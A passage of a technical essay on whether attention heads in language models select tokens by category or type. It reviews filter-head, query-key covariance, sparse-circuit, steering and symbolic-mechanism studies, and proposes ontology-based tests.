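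A type demand comes from the operation that will use the argument. For example, *juice* requires a Fruit even if nobody asks for one. The closest equivalent in a prompt would be a question such as "Which item on the list could someone juice?", which implies a category without naming it. The prompts in the experiments that produced the causality scores state the condition explicitly, as in "find the fruit" or "who is an actor by profession". Sen Sharma and colleagues also show filter heads attending to the odd one out in a list, where the model has to infer the condition, but they offer this as an illustration and didn't test it systematically.

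Filter heads can also apply conditions that wouldn't normally be types. When Sen Sharma and colleagues asked which statements in a short text were false, the heads attended to the ends of the false sentences, including one that credited Carl Sagan with a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*. A type checker doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, so "2 + 2 = 5" has the same type as "2 + 2 = 4". These are selected examples too, but they fit a general filtering mechanism better than one limited to a fixed set of types.

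A predicate can still become part of a type system. Some programming languages let a programmer define a type of non-zero numbers and write a division function that requires its divisor to have that type. The condition "is not zero" becomes a type because the function relies on it. Similarly, "is a fruit" would be a type in Llama-70B only if some later computation depended on receiving a fruit, and none of the filter-head experiments tested for this.

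The experiments still support the third claim, that categories cause selection, better than any probe or attention pattern could. Changing the queries of a small group of heads changes both what they attend to and what the model answers, and swapping keys has the corresponding effect. The controls make it unlikely that the source prompt's answer or its position explains these results. The evidence is strongest when an explicit request follows the list, and it applies to groups of heads rather than to single heads.

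For the fourth claim, there is good evidence that the heads don't depend on particular wording, but weak evidence that they don't depend on similarity. Their transfer between languages and formats is difficult to explain if they match particular words. But a model can represent "fruit" and its Thai translation close together, so a head that measures how close each item is to that region would also work in both languages. Lists that include both an olive and an orchard would be more informative, because an olive is an atypical fruit, while an orchard is closely associated with fruit but isn't one.

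## Where categories sit in query-key space

When Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the keys of a peach and a watch, the model's answer followed the key. But a key can contain much more than a category. In Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller Llama model, each head's keys have 128 components, which could also encode position, word identity and many other properties. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Andrew Lee, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues look for the part of query-key space that depends on one chosen property.

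### Contrastive covariance

Their method has four steps.

1. Collect many queries, each with some keys that match it on the chosen property and some that don't. If the prompt asks for a fruit, the keys of fruits match.
2. Multiply every component of each query by every component of each matching key, and average the results. This gives a matrix $C^+$. Do the same with the non-matching keys to get $C^-$.
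3. Subtract the second matrix from the first.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece pairs a direction in query space, $u_n$, with a direction in key space, $v_n$, and has a strength $\sigma_n$.

In symbols,

$$C^+ = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}], \qquad C^- = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

$$\Delta C = C^+ - C^- = \sum_n \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^{\top}$$

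The researchers estimate the property's rank, the number of dimensions it takes up, by counting the pieces needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared entries in $\Delta C$. They use "covariance" loosely, because they don't subtract the average query and key first.

As a made-up example, take a head with only two dimensions, and suppose every prompt asks for a fruit and produces the query (2, 1). The first component of a key is 1 for a fruit and −1 for a vehicle. The second is 1 for items early in the list and −1 for late ones, and half the items of each kind come early. The average fruit key is then (1, 0) and the average vehicle key is (−1, 0), so

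$$C^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^- = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx 4.47 \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 \\ 0.45 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Position has cancelled out, and the key direction (1, 0) reflects only the category. A single component reproduces the whole matrix, so its rank is one.

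The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ always add up to the average difference between the dot products of matching and non-matching pairs, which is 4 here. If they added up to zero, the keys could still distinguish fruits from vehicles, but on average the head would not score either kind higher.

The query direction is less specific to fruit than the key direction. It is the average query, so it includes the second component, which is unrelated to fruit.

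### A task with known hidden variables

The researchers first tried the method on a task they designed. A single attention head receives 16 items and a selector. Each item contains two hidden variables and a label. The selector contains the same two variables as one of the items, encoded differently, and the head has to attend to that item and report its label. In one version, each variable is a list of plus and minus ones. A list of three has eight possible values, which we can picture as the corners of a cube.

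The researchers isolated the first variable by comparing keys that match the selector on it with keys that don't, keeping the second variable the same in both. The second variable then contributes equally to $C^+$ and $C^-$ and cancels out.

When the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had, the method found the right rank for each variable. In a head with 16 dimensions and variables of three and five signs, the relevant parts of the keys and queries clustered at the corners of a cube, and each query fell in the same cluster as the keys it should match. When the parts encoding both variables were swapped between two keys, all of the attention moved from the correct item to the other one.

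When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the method no longer recovered the right ranks. In these heads, features were in superposition, meaning they shared dimensions and interfered with each other.

Superposition could make a head attend to items of the wrong category. For example, a two-dimensional head might space the keys of 12 categories evenly around a circle, with neighbouring categories 30 degrees apart. If an item of the requested category has a logit of 4, an item of a neighbouring category has a logit of about 3.5 and receives nearly 60% as much attention. The head would still favour the right category, but the size of its errors would depend on which categories happened to be neighbours.

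### Five categories in Llama

For Llama 3.1-8B, Andrew Lee and colleagues chose the three heads that gave the most attention to items of the requested category relative to all other items. They computed a separate $\Delta C$ for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each had rank one.

This sounds like a discovery about how the model represents categories, but the design nearly guarantees it. All the queries behind the fruit matrix come from requests for fruit. If those queries vary independently of the keys within each group, the averages separate:

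$$\Delta C = \bar{q}\,(\bar{k}^+ - \bar{k}^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average query, and $\bar{k}^+$ and $\bar{k}^-$ are the average keys of fruits and of other items. A product of this form has rank one whatever the head has learned. The independence isn't exact, because the request comes after the list, so the query can reflect the items. But the keys can't depend on the request, so we should still expect roughly rank one. In the two-dimensional example, citrus fruits could instead have keys of (1, 2) and all other fruits keys of (1, −2). If both groups were equally common, $\Delta C$ would be the same, although fruit keys would vary along two dimensions.

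The alignment of queries with keys is more informative. When the researchers projected both onto the five category directions, queries and keys formed clusters by category, and the query clusters were arranged like the key clusters. Some alignment was inevitable because the heads were chosen for attending to the requested items, but the plots also show that the alignment is visible in a small part of the space.

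They then tested whether this part of the space affects attention. Let $P$ be the projection onto the five key directions. For a requested item, such as a fruit, and another item, such as an animal, they exchanged only these components:

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{fruit}} = k_{\text{fruit}} + P\,(k_{\text{animal}} - k_{\text{fruit}})$$

$$\tilde{k}_{\text{animal}} = k_{\text{animal}} + P\,(k_{\text{fruit}} - k_{\text{animal}})$$

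The other 123 dimensions of each key stayed the same. Across 1,000 test lists, much of the attention moved from the requested item to the other one, but some stayed where it was. Exchanging five random dimensions had a far smaller effect. The researchers ran the same intervention on Qwen 3-4B, a language model from Alibaba.

The random baseline is easy to beat, because five random directions out of 128 contain, on average, only about 4% of the squared difference between two keys. A harder comparison would use five directions that capture a difference between words other than category, such as how common they are. The experiment also measured only attention, so it doesn't show how often the exchange would change Llama's answer.

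The directions may also encode more than category. In the designed task, the researchers could hold the second hidden variable constant. Nobody can do this with real words, because fruits differ from vehicles in many ways besides category, and the method combines all of these differences into one direction.

A plot of the keys for 13 categories leaves the same doubt, because similarity of meaning explains the whole plot more simply than category inclusion does. Birds lie near animals and fruit lies near food, as we would expect if the keys reflected that every bird is an animal. But countries also lie near states and cities, even though no city is a kind of country.

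### Order and identity in the same head

In the second application, a prompt says which of several boxes contains a hat, which contains jam, and so on, and then asks which box the jam is in. All the candidate answers are box labels, so the model needs something other than category to choose between them.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three ways a model might do this. The positional mechanism uses the order in which objects were mentioned, so if the jam came second, it retrieves the second box. The lexical mechanism retrieves the box paired with the word "jam". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step must already have found, so it fails if researchers copy the pointer into a text that doesn't contain that answer.

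Andrew Lee and colleagues looked for order and identity in query-key space, using 3,000 prompts with nine objects and boxes each. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled the list, then compared boxes in the matching position with boxes in other positions. To isolate identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the object being asked about with a different one, such as a pen. They took the matching key from the original object's box and the non-matching key from the box of the object that the copy asks about.

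Matching by order usually had rank two or three, and matching by identity usually had rank nine or ten. These ranks are more informative than the rank of one for each category, because the queries now vary along with the keys they should match. Nine unrelated position labels could have taken up as many as eight dimensions. A rank of only two or three would make sense if the head arranges positions along a curve, so that the second position lies closer to the third than to the ninth.

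Swapping either component between the correct box and another moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions of the same rank had a negligible effect. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers hadn't used to find them.

An attention logit is linear in the query, so the researchers could also divide it into contributions. They split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder:

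$$s_i = \frac{q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_{\text{identity}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In the researchers' example, one head relied more on identity than on order, and each part gave some support to a wrong box. The attention weights alone might have hidden these errors. The two parts left a substantial remainder unexplained, and the reflexive mechanism, which the researchers didn't look for, could account for some of it. If the order and identity directions overlap, the split between them also depends on which part is removed first.

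This result matters for typed selection because the contributions add up. Suppose the requested category is fruit, and being a fruit adds 3 to an item's logit while satisfying some other criterion adds 4. A vehicle that satisfies the other criterion will then receive more attention than a fruit that doesn't. A type check would exclude the vehicle before considering anything else. To show that a category works as a requirement, researchers would need to test whether strong evidence on another criterion can outweigh it.

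### Methods that don't choose the categories first

Andrew Lee and colleagues caution that what their method finds depends on how the researcher defines a feature when choosing matching and non-matching pairs, and that the model may divide things up differently. Even in the task they designed, a head with enough dimensions usually matched each independent component of a hidden variable separately instead of treating the variable as a single unit.

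With real words the risk is greater, because almost any division of the vocabulary will produce some average difference between keys. If we compared the keys of words for things found in kitchens with the keys of all other words, we would probably get a direction, and exchanging the keys' components along it might move some attention. We still couldn't conclude that "found in kitchens" is one of the model's categories.

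Other methods first find features without reference to any category, then examine which ones interact. Several use sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an internal vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually label a direction by reading the texts that activate it. If $f_a(x)$ is the strength of feature $a$ in vector $x$ and $d_a$ is its direction, the attention logit is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

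$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b$$

If a head had learned to select fruit by type, we might find one large term in its attention score, from the interaction between a "request for fruit" feature in the query and a "fruit" feature in the key.

#### Pairs of features in Claude

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads appear to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally" in a small set of heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".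 This intervention is narrower than replacing a whole key, and unlike in the Llama exchange, the researchers measured its effect on the model's answer.

The heads also combine criteria. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", one interaction links "Mary" in the query with "the word after Mary" in the key, and another links the "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides. The cross terms are weak, so the two criteria work largely independently, much as order and identity do in Llama.

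In some heads, the query and key features are of different kinds. At the first mention of "Sally", "first name" features in the query interact with "title before a name" features in the key, such as those for "Aunt" and "Mr.". The prompt contains no request for a title, so this resembles an argument slot more than an explicit request for a fruit does. But the title is also the previous word, and Kamath and colleagues leave the effect of position for future work.

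When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit. Most surprisingly, other heads, which they call discordance heads, attend more strongly if the two don't fit, as with "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. A transformer can therefore learn to signal a mismatch instead of merely giving it little attention. But "the banana is red" is a false statement rather than a type error, since it combines a noun and a colour correctly.

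Kamath and colleagues present case studies, so they don't show how common these interactions are. Their method also explains individual logits, but attention depends on how the logits of different tokens compare. An important reason a head attends to one word may be that something lowered the logits of the others, and they can't yet find such effects automatically.

#### Rules in GPT-2

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turned pairs of features into rules for GPT-2 small. For example, a rule might be that the head promotes "English" if a Canadian city occurs earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks". They tested how well such rules predict whether a feature of a head's output is active. About 100 rules described most features well, but the descriptions were worse in later layers. The test was fairly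 easy because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all.

The number of rules matters when judging whether attention uses categories. A single rule about Canadian cities would apply even to a city that the researchers hadn't tried, whereas a hundred rules about individual words could describe the same behaviour on familiar text without any category. The clearest examples come from the first layer, where the features correspond to tokens. One rule there links "then" to an earlier "If".

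Rules can also fail because of other words in the text. One feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses. If "twitter" occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. More than a quarter of the features had a distractor of this kind. Looking only at texts that activate a feature would not reveal its distractors, so a head that seems to select fruit could have unnoticed exceptions.

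#### Directions in the weights

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) instead start from the head's weights and decompose the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. They prove that if a head should attend only when one feature is in the query token and another is in the key token, the ideal matrix has rank one. Its two singular vectors point exactly along those features if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. When the researchers spread the features as unevenly as in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

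The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence. If the singular vectors match features, a few of them should be enough to explain why a head attends to a particular token. They measured this with relative attention, which is the logit of the chosen token minus the average logit of the other tokens. Franco and Crovella (2025) had used this measure earlier in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. The test sentence says that Simon and Andrew were working at a restaurant and that Simon decided to give a basketball to someone, and the model has to supply "Andrew". In Pythia-160M, a small model with public training checkpoints, one to four singular vectors were typically enough in the heads they studied. The pattern emerged during training and disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it isn't a general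 consequence of the architecture. The result shows that the head uses few directions, but it doesn't identify what each one represents.

In their simplified model, a head with five dimensions had to learn up to ten pairs of features. It kept the most important pairs on separate directions and put the least important ones together on the weakest direction, where it couldn't distinguish them. If heads in language models behave like this, a head could select common categories cleanly but confuse rarer ones, and a test with only five familiar categories wouldn't reveal this.

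The attention head may be the wrong unit to analyze. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into rank-one parts. They trained these parts to preserve the model's output even when an adversary chose which unneeded parts to disable. In one layer, a query part that responds to "is" and similar verbs interacts with a key part that responds to "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". The key parts they describe respond to particular words, punctuation and positions, which are narrower than a category like fruit.

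Every query and key part in that layer spanned more than one head. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether this kind of decomposition separates real connections from interference in a model where the interference is known. If query and key parts also span several heads in larger models, that could help explain why Sen Sharma and colleagues had to replace the queries of many heads together. The test for fruit might be a single learned interaction, with each of several heads computing only part of it.

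## Carrying a type as opposed to selecting by type

A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values determine what it moves, so information about types could be in either part. The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found use a category to choose a token. Another head might choose a token by something else, such as the variable name next to it, and copy the token's type onward.

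Programs make the difference easy to see because their types are explicit. Here is the start of one in Python:

```python
count = 0
current = set()
```

Suppose the next line begins with `current`, which holds a set. A likely continuation is `.add`, which puts an item into a set. `+=` would be wrong because it can lengthen a string but causes an error with a set. To predict `.add`, a head can search for the place where `current` got its value and copy the fact that it is a set. If the next line instead begins with `for item in`, the next name should refer to something the program can loop over, such as a set rather than a number. A head could search by type and copy the name it finds.

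| Start of the line | What the head searches for | What the head moves |
|---|---|---|
| `current` | the name `current` | the type, a set |
| `for item in` | a type it can loop over | the name `current` |

A type checker mostly works as in the first row. It looks up a variable by name, finds its type and checks whether the operation allows that type. Searching by type is less common, but the Scala compiler does it when it fills in a missing argument with any available value of the required type. The thesis that attention heads have typed arguments describes searching by type. A model could therefore respect the types in a program, much as a type checker does, even if none of its heads select by type.

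### A set or a string

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced how a small OpenAI model decides between `.add` and `+=`. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each part connects to few others. Sparsity may also make single components of queries and keys meaningful, because the rotations that leave an ordinary head's attention unchanged would usually make the zero weights nonzero.

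The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, a program creates a variable as either `set()` or an empty string, `""`, and the model has to continue a later line that begins with that variable. The two versions of each program differ only in this initial value. The circuit the researchers describe comes from a variant of the task in which the variable is always named `current`.

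To find the circuit, they trained a mask that deletes as many parts of the model as possible while it still performs the task. A deleted part keeps its average value from the training data, whatever the input. They usually stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. In the circuit that remained, two heads do the main work:

1. At the token `set()` or `""`, head 73 in layer 4 attends to recent tokens and copies the embedding of `current` from one of them. The vector at the initial value now also contains the variable's name.
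2. When `current` appears again at the end of the text, head 26 in layer 6 uses the embedding of `current` in both its query and its key. It attends to the initial value and copies information from there to the last token, where the model reads off the answer.

The two heads use four query and key channels and three value channels, where a channel is one component of a query, key or value vector.

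To see where the type enters, write $e_{\text{name}}$ for the embedding of `current` and $e_{\text{init}}$ for that of `set()` or `""`. After the first step, the vector at the initial value is roughly $e_{\text{init}} + e_{\text{name}}$, ignoring everything else. If the description of the second head is right, its logit and the information it moves are roughly

$$s \propto (W_Q\, e_{\text{name}}) \cdot (W_K\, e_{\text{name}}), \qquad W_O W_V\, e_{\text{init}}$$

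Replacing `set()` with `""` would change only the second expression. The head would attend to the same position with the same strength but move different information.

In this circuit, a later computation depends on the type that the head delivers, since `.add` is right only for a set. None of the filter-head experiments tested this kind of dependence. The circuit is also evidence about a function's result, whereas Goyal and Bengio's argument covers only its input.

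But the head may be carrying less than a type. Each type in the task has exactly one initial value, so the circuit could be passing on only which of two tokens it found. To carry a type, it would have to treat `set()`, `{1, 2}` and `set(names)` alike, because all three create sets. The task doesn't test other ways of creating a set. Gao and colleagues chose these two types because of how the model splits text into tokens.

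Another of their circuits does select by a category, though one with only two members. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward layer computes two signals, which a later attention head uses as its key and value. The key signal represents the category and is positive at any opening quotation mark. The value signal represents the difference between the two members and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head's query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to an opening quotation mark and copies whether it is single or double.

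### How far to trust the circuit

The researchers are less sure of the set-or-string circuit than of the quotation-mark circuit. They are "confident" about how the model closes strings, but only "believe" that it tracks a variable's type in the way described. They present the set-or-string circuit as partly interpretable and its diagram as rough. Its channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit, and the researchers say the circuit may be difficult to understand without data from the task.

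They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and used activation patching to check their descriptions of the parts, but they don't report the results of those checks for this circuit. Across their tasks in general, the pruned circuits still performed well with everything else deleted, and deleting the circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance. These tests show that a circuit matters for a task, but not that the model matches variables by name.

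Because the name is fixed, it is harder to show that the head matches on it. If a program contains only one `set()` or `""`, a head could select by category, searching for any initial value of either kind, and give the same answers. The evidence for a match on the name therefore comes from inspecting the weights, and it covers only one name. Gao and colleagues also have a version of the task in which the name varies, and they mention that its circuit includes a step that copies the name.

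They point out that activation patching would not detect this step. Both programs in a pair use the same variable name, so replacing the name information in one run with that from the other changes nothing. Patching can detect only what differs between two runs, so the experiments on filter heads have the same limitation.

#### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, posted in February 2026 by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model in most comparisons, but the pruning method also produced circuits that don't match what the full model does.

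One task was to continue "when mia was at the park," with "she", and a similar sentence about Leo with "he". A circuit of about 10 nodes (single neurons or channels) was enough. The researcher then made the task nonsensical by changing the required answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but the result suggests that deleting enough of a network can create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

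Pruning can also remove selection from a head that relies on it. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every token because all of its query and key channels are gone. It still moves the right information because its remaining value channels respond strongly only to names. Anyone who studied only the pruned circuit would conclude that this head doesn't select anything.

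A third result concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match Leo. In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. The full model still completed 81% of sentences correctly when both names had the same gender, which shows that it mostly matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed only the opposite-gender rule and failed when the names had the same gender.

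The replication did not test the set-or-string circuit or any other Python task. It also set deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which the researcher thinks in hindsight may give more faithful circuits. The set-or-string circuit, as described, keeps four query and key channels, so its head can't have lost its attention pattern. But the programs about `current`, like the sentences about Leo and Mia, may fit more than one rule. Adding a second variable, such as `other = ""`, would help, because a search for any initial value could then find the wrong one.

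Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that deleting parts in this way is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that any two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that any supposedly irrelevant part work equally well with values taken from other texts. They say their circuits don't fully pass it, but they still claim "considerable rigor" in the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

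Their best evidence against the criticism comes from a different circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would lower this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the full model is much harder to explain as an effect of pruning, but they report no comparable prediction for sets and strings.

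*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses a language model to write a short explanation of when a single weight matters, then checks the explanation on new text from the full training distribution, without pruning for particular tasks. By this measure, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models are interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones. This supports sparse training, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no adequate explanation, and those in the set-or-string circuit may be among them.

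### Type prediction in ordinary code models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so evidence about larger models has to come from other methods. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) studied two ordinary code models, the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase. The models had to fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. For example, if a function called `palindrome` compares its argument with the argument's reverse, the expected annotation is `str`, for a string.

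The researchers started with real programs in which the model predicted the right type. They then renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, until the prediction became wrong. None of these edits changes what a program does. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the smaller model predict a made-up type instead of the correct one, `dict`.

They tried to undo the damage by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors while it runs. To get this vector for a layer $\ell$, they subtracted the residual-stream vector at the last token of each edited program, $x^-$, from the corresponding vector for the original, $x^+$, and averaged the differences over the dataset $D$:

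$$t_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x^+,\, x^-) \in D} \left( A_\ell(x^+) - A_\ell(x^-) \right)$$

They added these vectors to the last token in five neighbouring layers and tested them on held-out programs. Without steering, accuracy on the edited programs is zero by design. The results for the smaller model include a comparison with random vectors.

| Edit | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
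|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The result for renamed types is striking because the vector doesn't depend on the program. It averages over many different answers, with at most 25 examples of any one type, so it can't encode the right type for a particular program, which the model must still work out. Vectors also transferred between languages. On programs with renamed types, vectors computed from TypeScript reached 0.85 in Python, and vectors computed from Python reached 0.77 in TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types, which the edits prevent it from using and the vector reactivates.

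Their conclusion fits renamed variables much less well. With these, steering was only 3 to 7 points better than a random vector, and still only 9 points better for Python in the larger model. One explanation is that names such as `config` supply much of the evidence for a type, and steering can't restore evidence that is no longer in the program. A model that infers `dict` from the word "config" has learned to associate a name with a type, without tracing how the program uses the variable.

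These experiments change the residual stream and don't examine individual heads. The task also requires the model to produce a type, not to find a variable of a given type. The results are therefore evidence that code models compute types and can use them in their output, but they don't show whether any head selects by type.

### Heads that write the kind of answer

For some prompts, a head's output names a category before the model has produced an answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the outputs of heads into words using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the one that scores possible next words, directly to an internal vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 produced "cities" and "towns" for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", and "companies" and "firms"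 for "The company that produces Mini E is". The researchers call such heads lexical task heads and distinguish them from retrieval heads, whose outputs name the answer, such as "Tokyo".

The head also produced "cities" for the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". The model had inferred the kind of answer from the examples. This is closer to a type demand than an instruction to find the fruit is, because the category comes from the operation that the examples illustrate.

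The heads seem to describe the task in general, and to name a category only when that is a natural way to describe it. "Cities" could be read as the return type of a function from countries to capitals. But for "The antonym of push is", the corresponding heads produced "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the operation, whereas the return type would be something like "verb". For a task on plurals, the heads produced "multiple". The definition is also lenient, since a head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a list of suitable terms.

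Yang and colleagues tested whether these outputs affect the answer. They recorded the heads' average outputs on full prompts, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's normal performance across the 17 tasks they tested. Outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have this effect. About 73% of the heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples.

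When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer. If the insertion changed only the last token, the vector at "Japan" stayed the same, and so did the value that each retrieval head could read from it. Under the attention formula, a retrieval head's output could then change only through its attention weights or through what it read at the last token. So the word "cities" might affect a later query, but that query would make the head attend to "Japan", which is a country. The category would then describe the result of the operation, whereas a filter head that searches for fruit uses the category to describe the item it reads from.

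None of the prompts shown for this experiment lists several candidates of different kinds, so it doesn't test whether a later head would use "cities" to choose Tokyo over a river or a currency. The model's errors do suggest that the category has a graded influence. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the producer of the Bluesmobile, a film car made by Dodge, but it answers "America". The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and its example fits both "producer" and "country". Prompts like this one activated the heads for producers less and the heads for countries more. In other prompts the model named the film, *The Blues Brothers*, which is neither a producer nor a country. The researchers attribute such errors to a task signal too weak to override ordinary association.

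### Labels that stand for any word

Some heads appear to give different words the same abstract label. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama3-70B infers abstract rules. In the rule ABA, for example, the third item repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp". After a few examples, a model that has inferred the rule should continue "spoon, cloud" with "spoon".

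The paper describes three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert tokens into abstract variables, such as A and B, based on the relations between the tokens. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that belongs to the predicted variable. These are different from the retrieval heads that name the capital of Japan.

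If this account is right, the last stage uses an abstract label to find a concrete word, the reverse of the set-or-string circuit, in which head 26 uses a concrete name to find something more abstract. Together, the stages show how a model could attach a label to a token and later select by that label, as typed selection would require.

However, the labels A and B are roles, since "lamp" is A in "lamp, river, lamp" and B in "river, lamp, river". The rule also accepts any word as A, so there is no class of words for a head to check.

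*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that three heads in the first layer of another model behave like symbol abstraction heads, with consistent results from three tests. The researchers patched the outputs of individual heads between texts that follow different rules, and patching these three heads had the expected effect. They also compared the heads' internal representations across texts, to check that the heads encode the variable and not just the token, and examined where the heads attend.

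The set-or-string task doesn't allow that comparison across tokens, because it has only one initial value for each type. A similar test with types would create sets in several ways and check whether they all receive the same label. It would then need a line such as `for item in`, where a later head has to find a variable by that label without being given its name.

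## Whether attention respects an explicit ontology

Every set in Python is something a program can loop over, so a head that accepts a variable as a set should also accept it as something to loop over. An ontology makes such relations explicit, and the last of the five claims is partly that heads follow them.

The claim that attention respects an explicit ontology is meaningful only if a head could violate that ontology. Three laws define what counts as a violation. As before, let $S(A)$ be the items whose logits exceed that of the start-of-text token when the prompt asks for an $A$.

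1. *Subsumption.* If every $A$ is a $B$, then $S(A) \subseteq S(B)$, which is the functor condition stated earlier.
2. *Disjointness.* If no $A$ is a $B$, then $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ share no items.
3. *Inheritance.* If every $A$ has property $P$, apart from a stated set of exceptions $E$, then $S(A) \setminus E \subseteq S(P)$. If birds can fly, except for penguins and some others, a head that selects a robin as a bird also selects it when the prompt asks for something that can fly.

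Researchers have to list the exceptions before the test, or they could explain away any failure by calling it an exception. They also have to exclude attention heads that pass only because they select nothing.

The attention formula doesn't guarantee any of them. Write $k_0$ for the key of the start-of-text token, and ignore the adjustment for word order. The head selects an item with key $k$ exactly when

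$$q \cdot (k - k_0) > 0$$

so the keys it selects lie on one side of a flat boundary through $k_0$. Every request has its own boundary, but all the boundaries pass through the same point. One of these regions can lie inside another only if the two are identical. If the queries for "bird" and "animal" point in different directions, there is always some possible key that the head would select as a bird but not as an animal. Two regions can avoid each other only if their queries point in opposite directions, and three categories can't all be opposite to one another. A head can therefore obey the laws only because real words have keys in a limited part of the space. Which words the researchers test matters a great deal.

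### Correcting the score

A subsumption check gives an attention head the same list with two requests, one for a narrow category and one for a broader category that contains it. The head passes if it also selects, for the broad request, every item it selects for the narrow one. A head that passed 170 of 200 checks would score 0.85.

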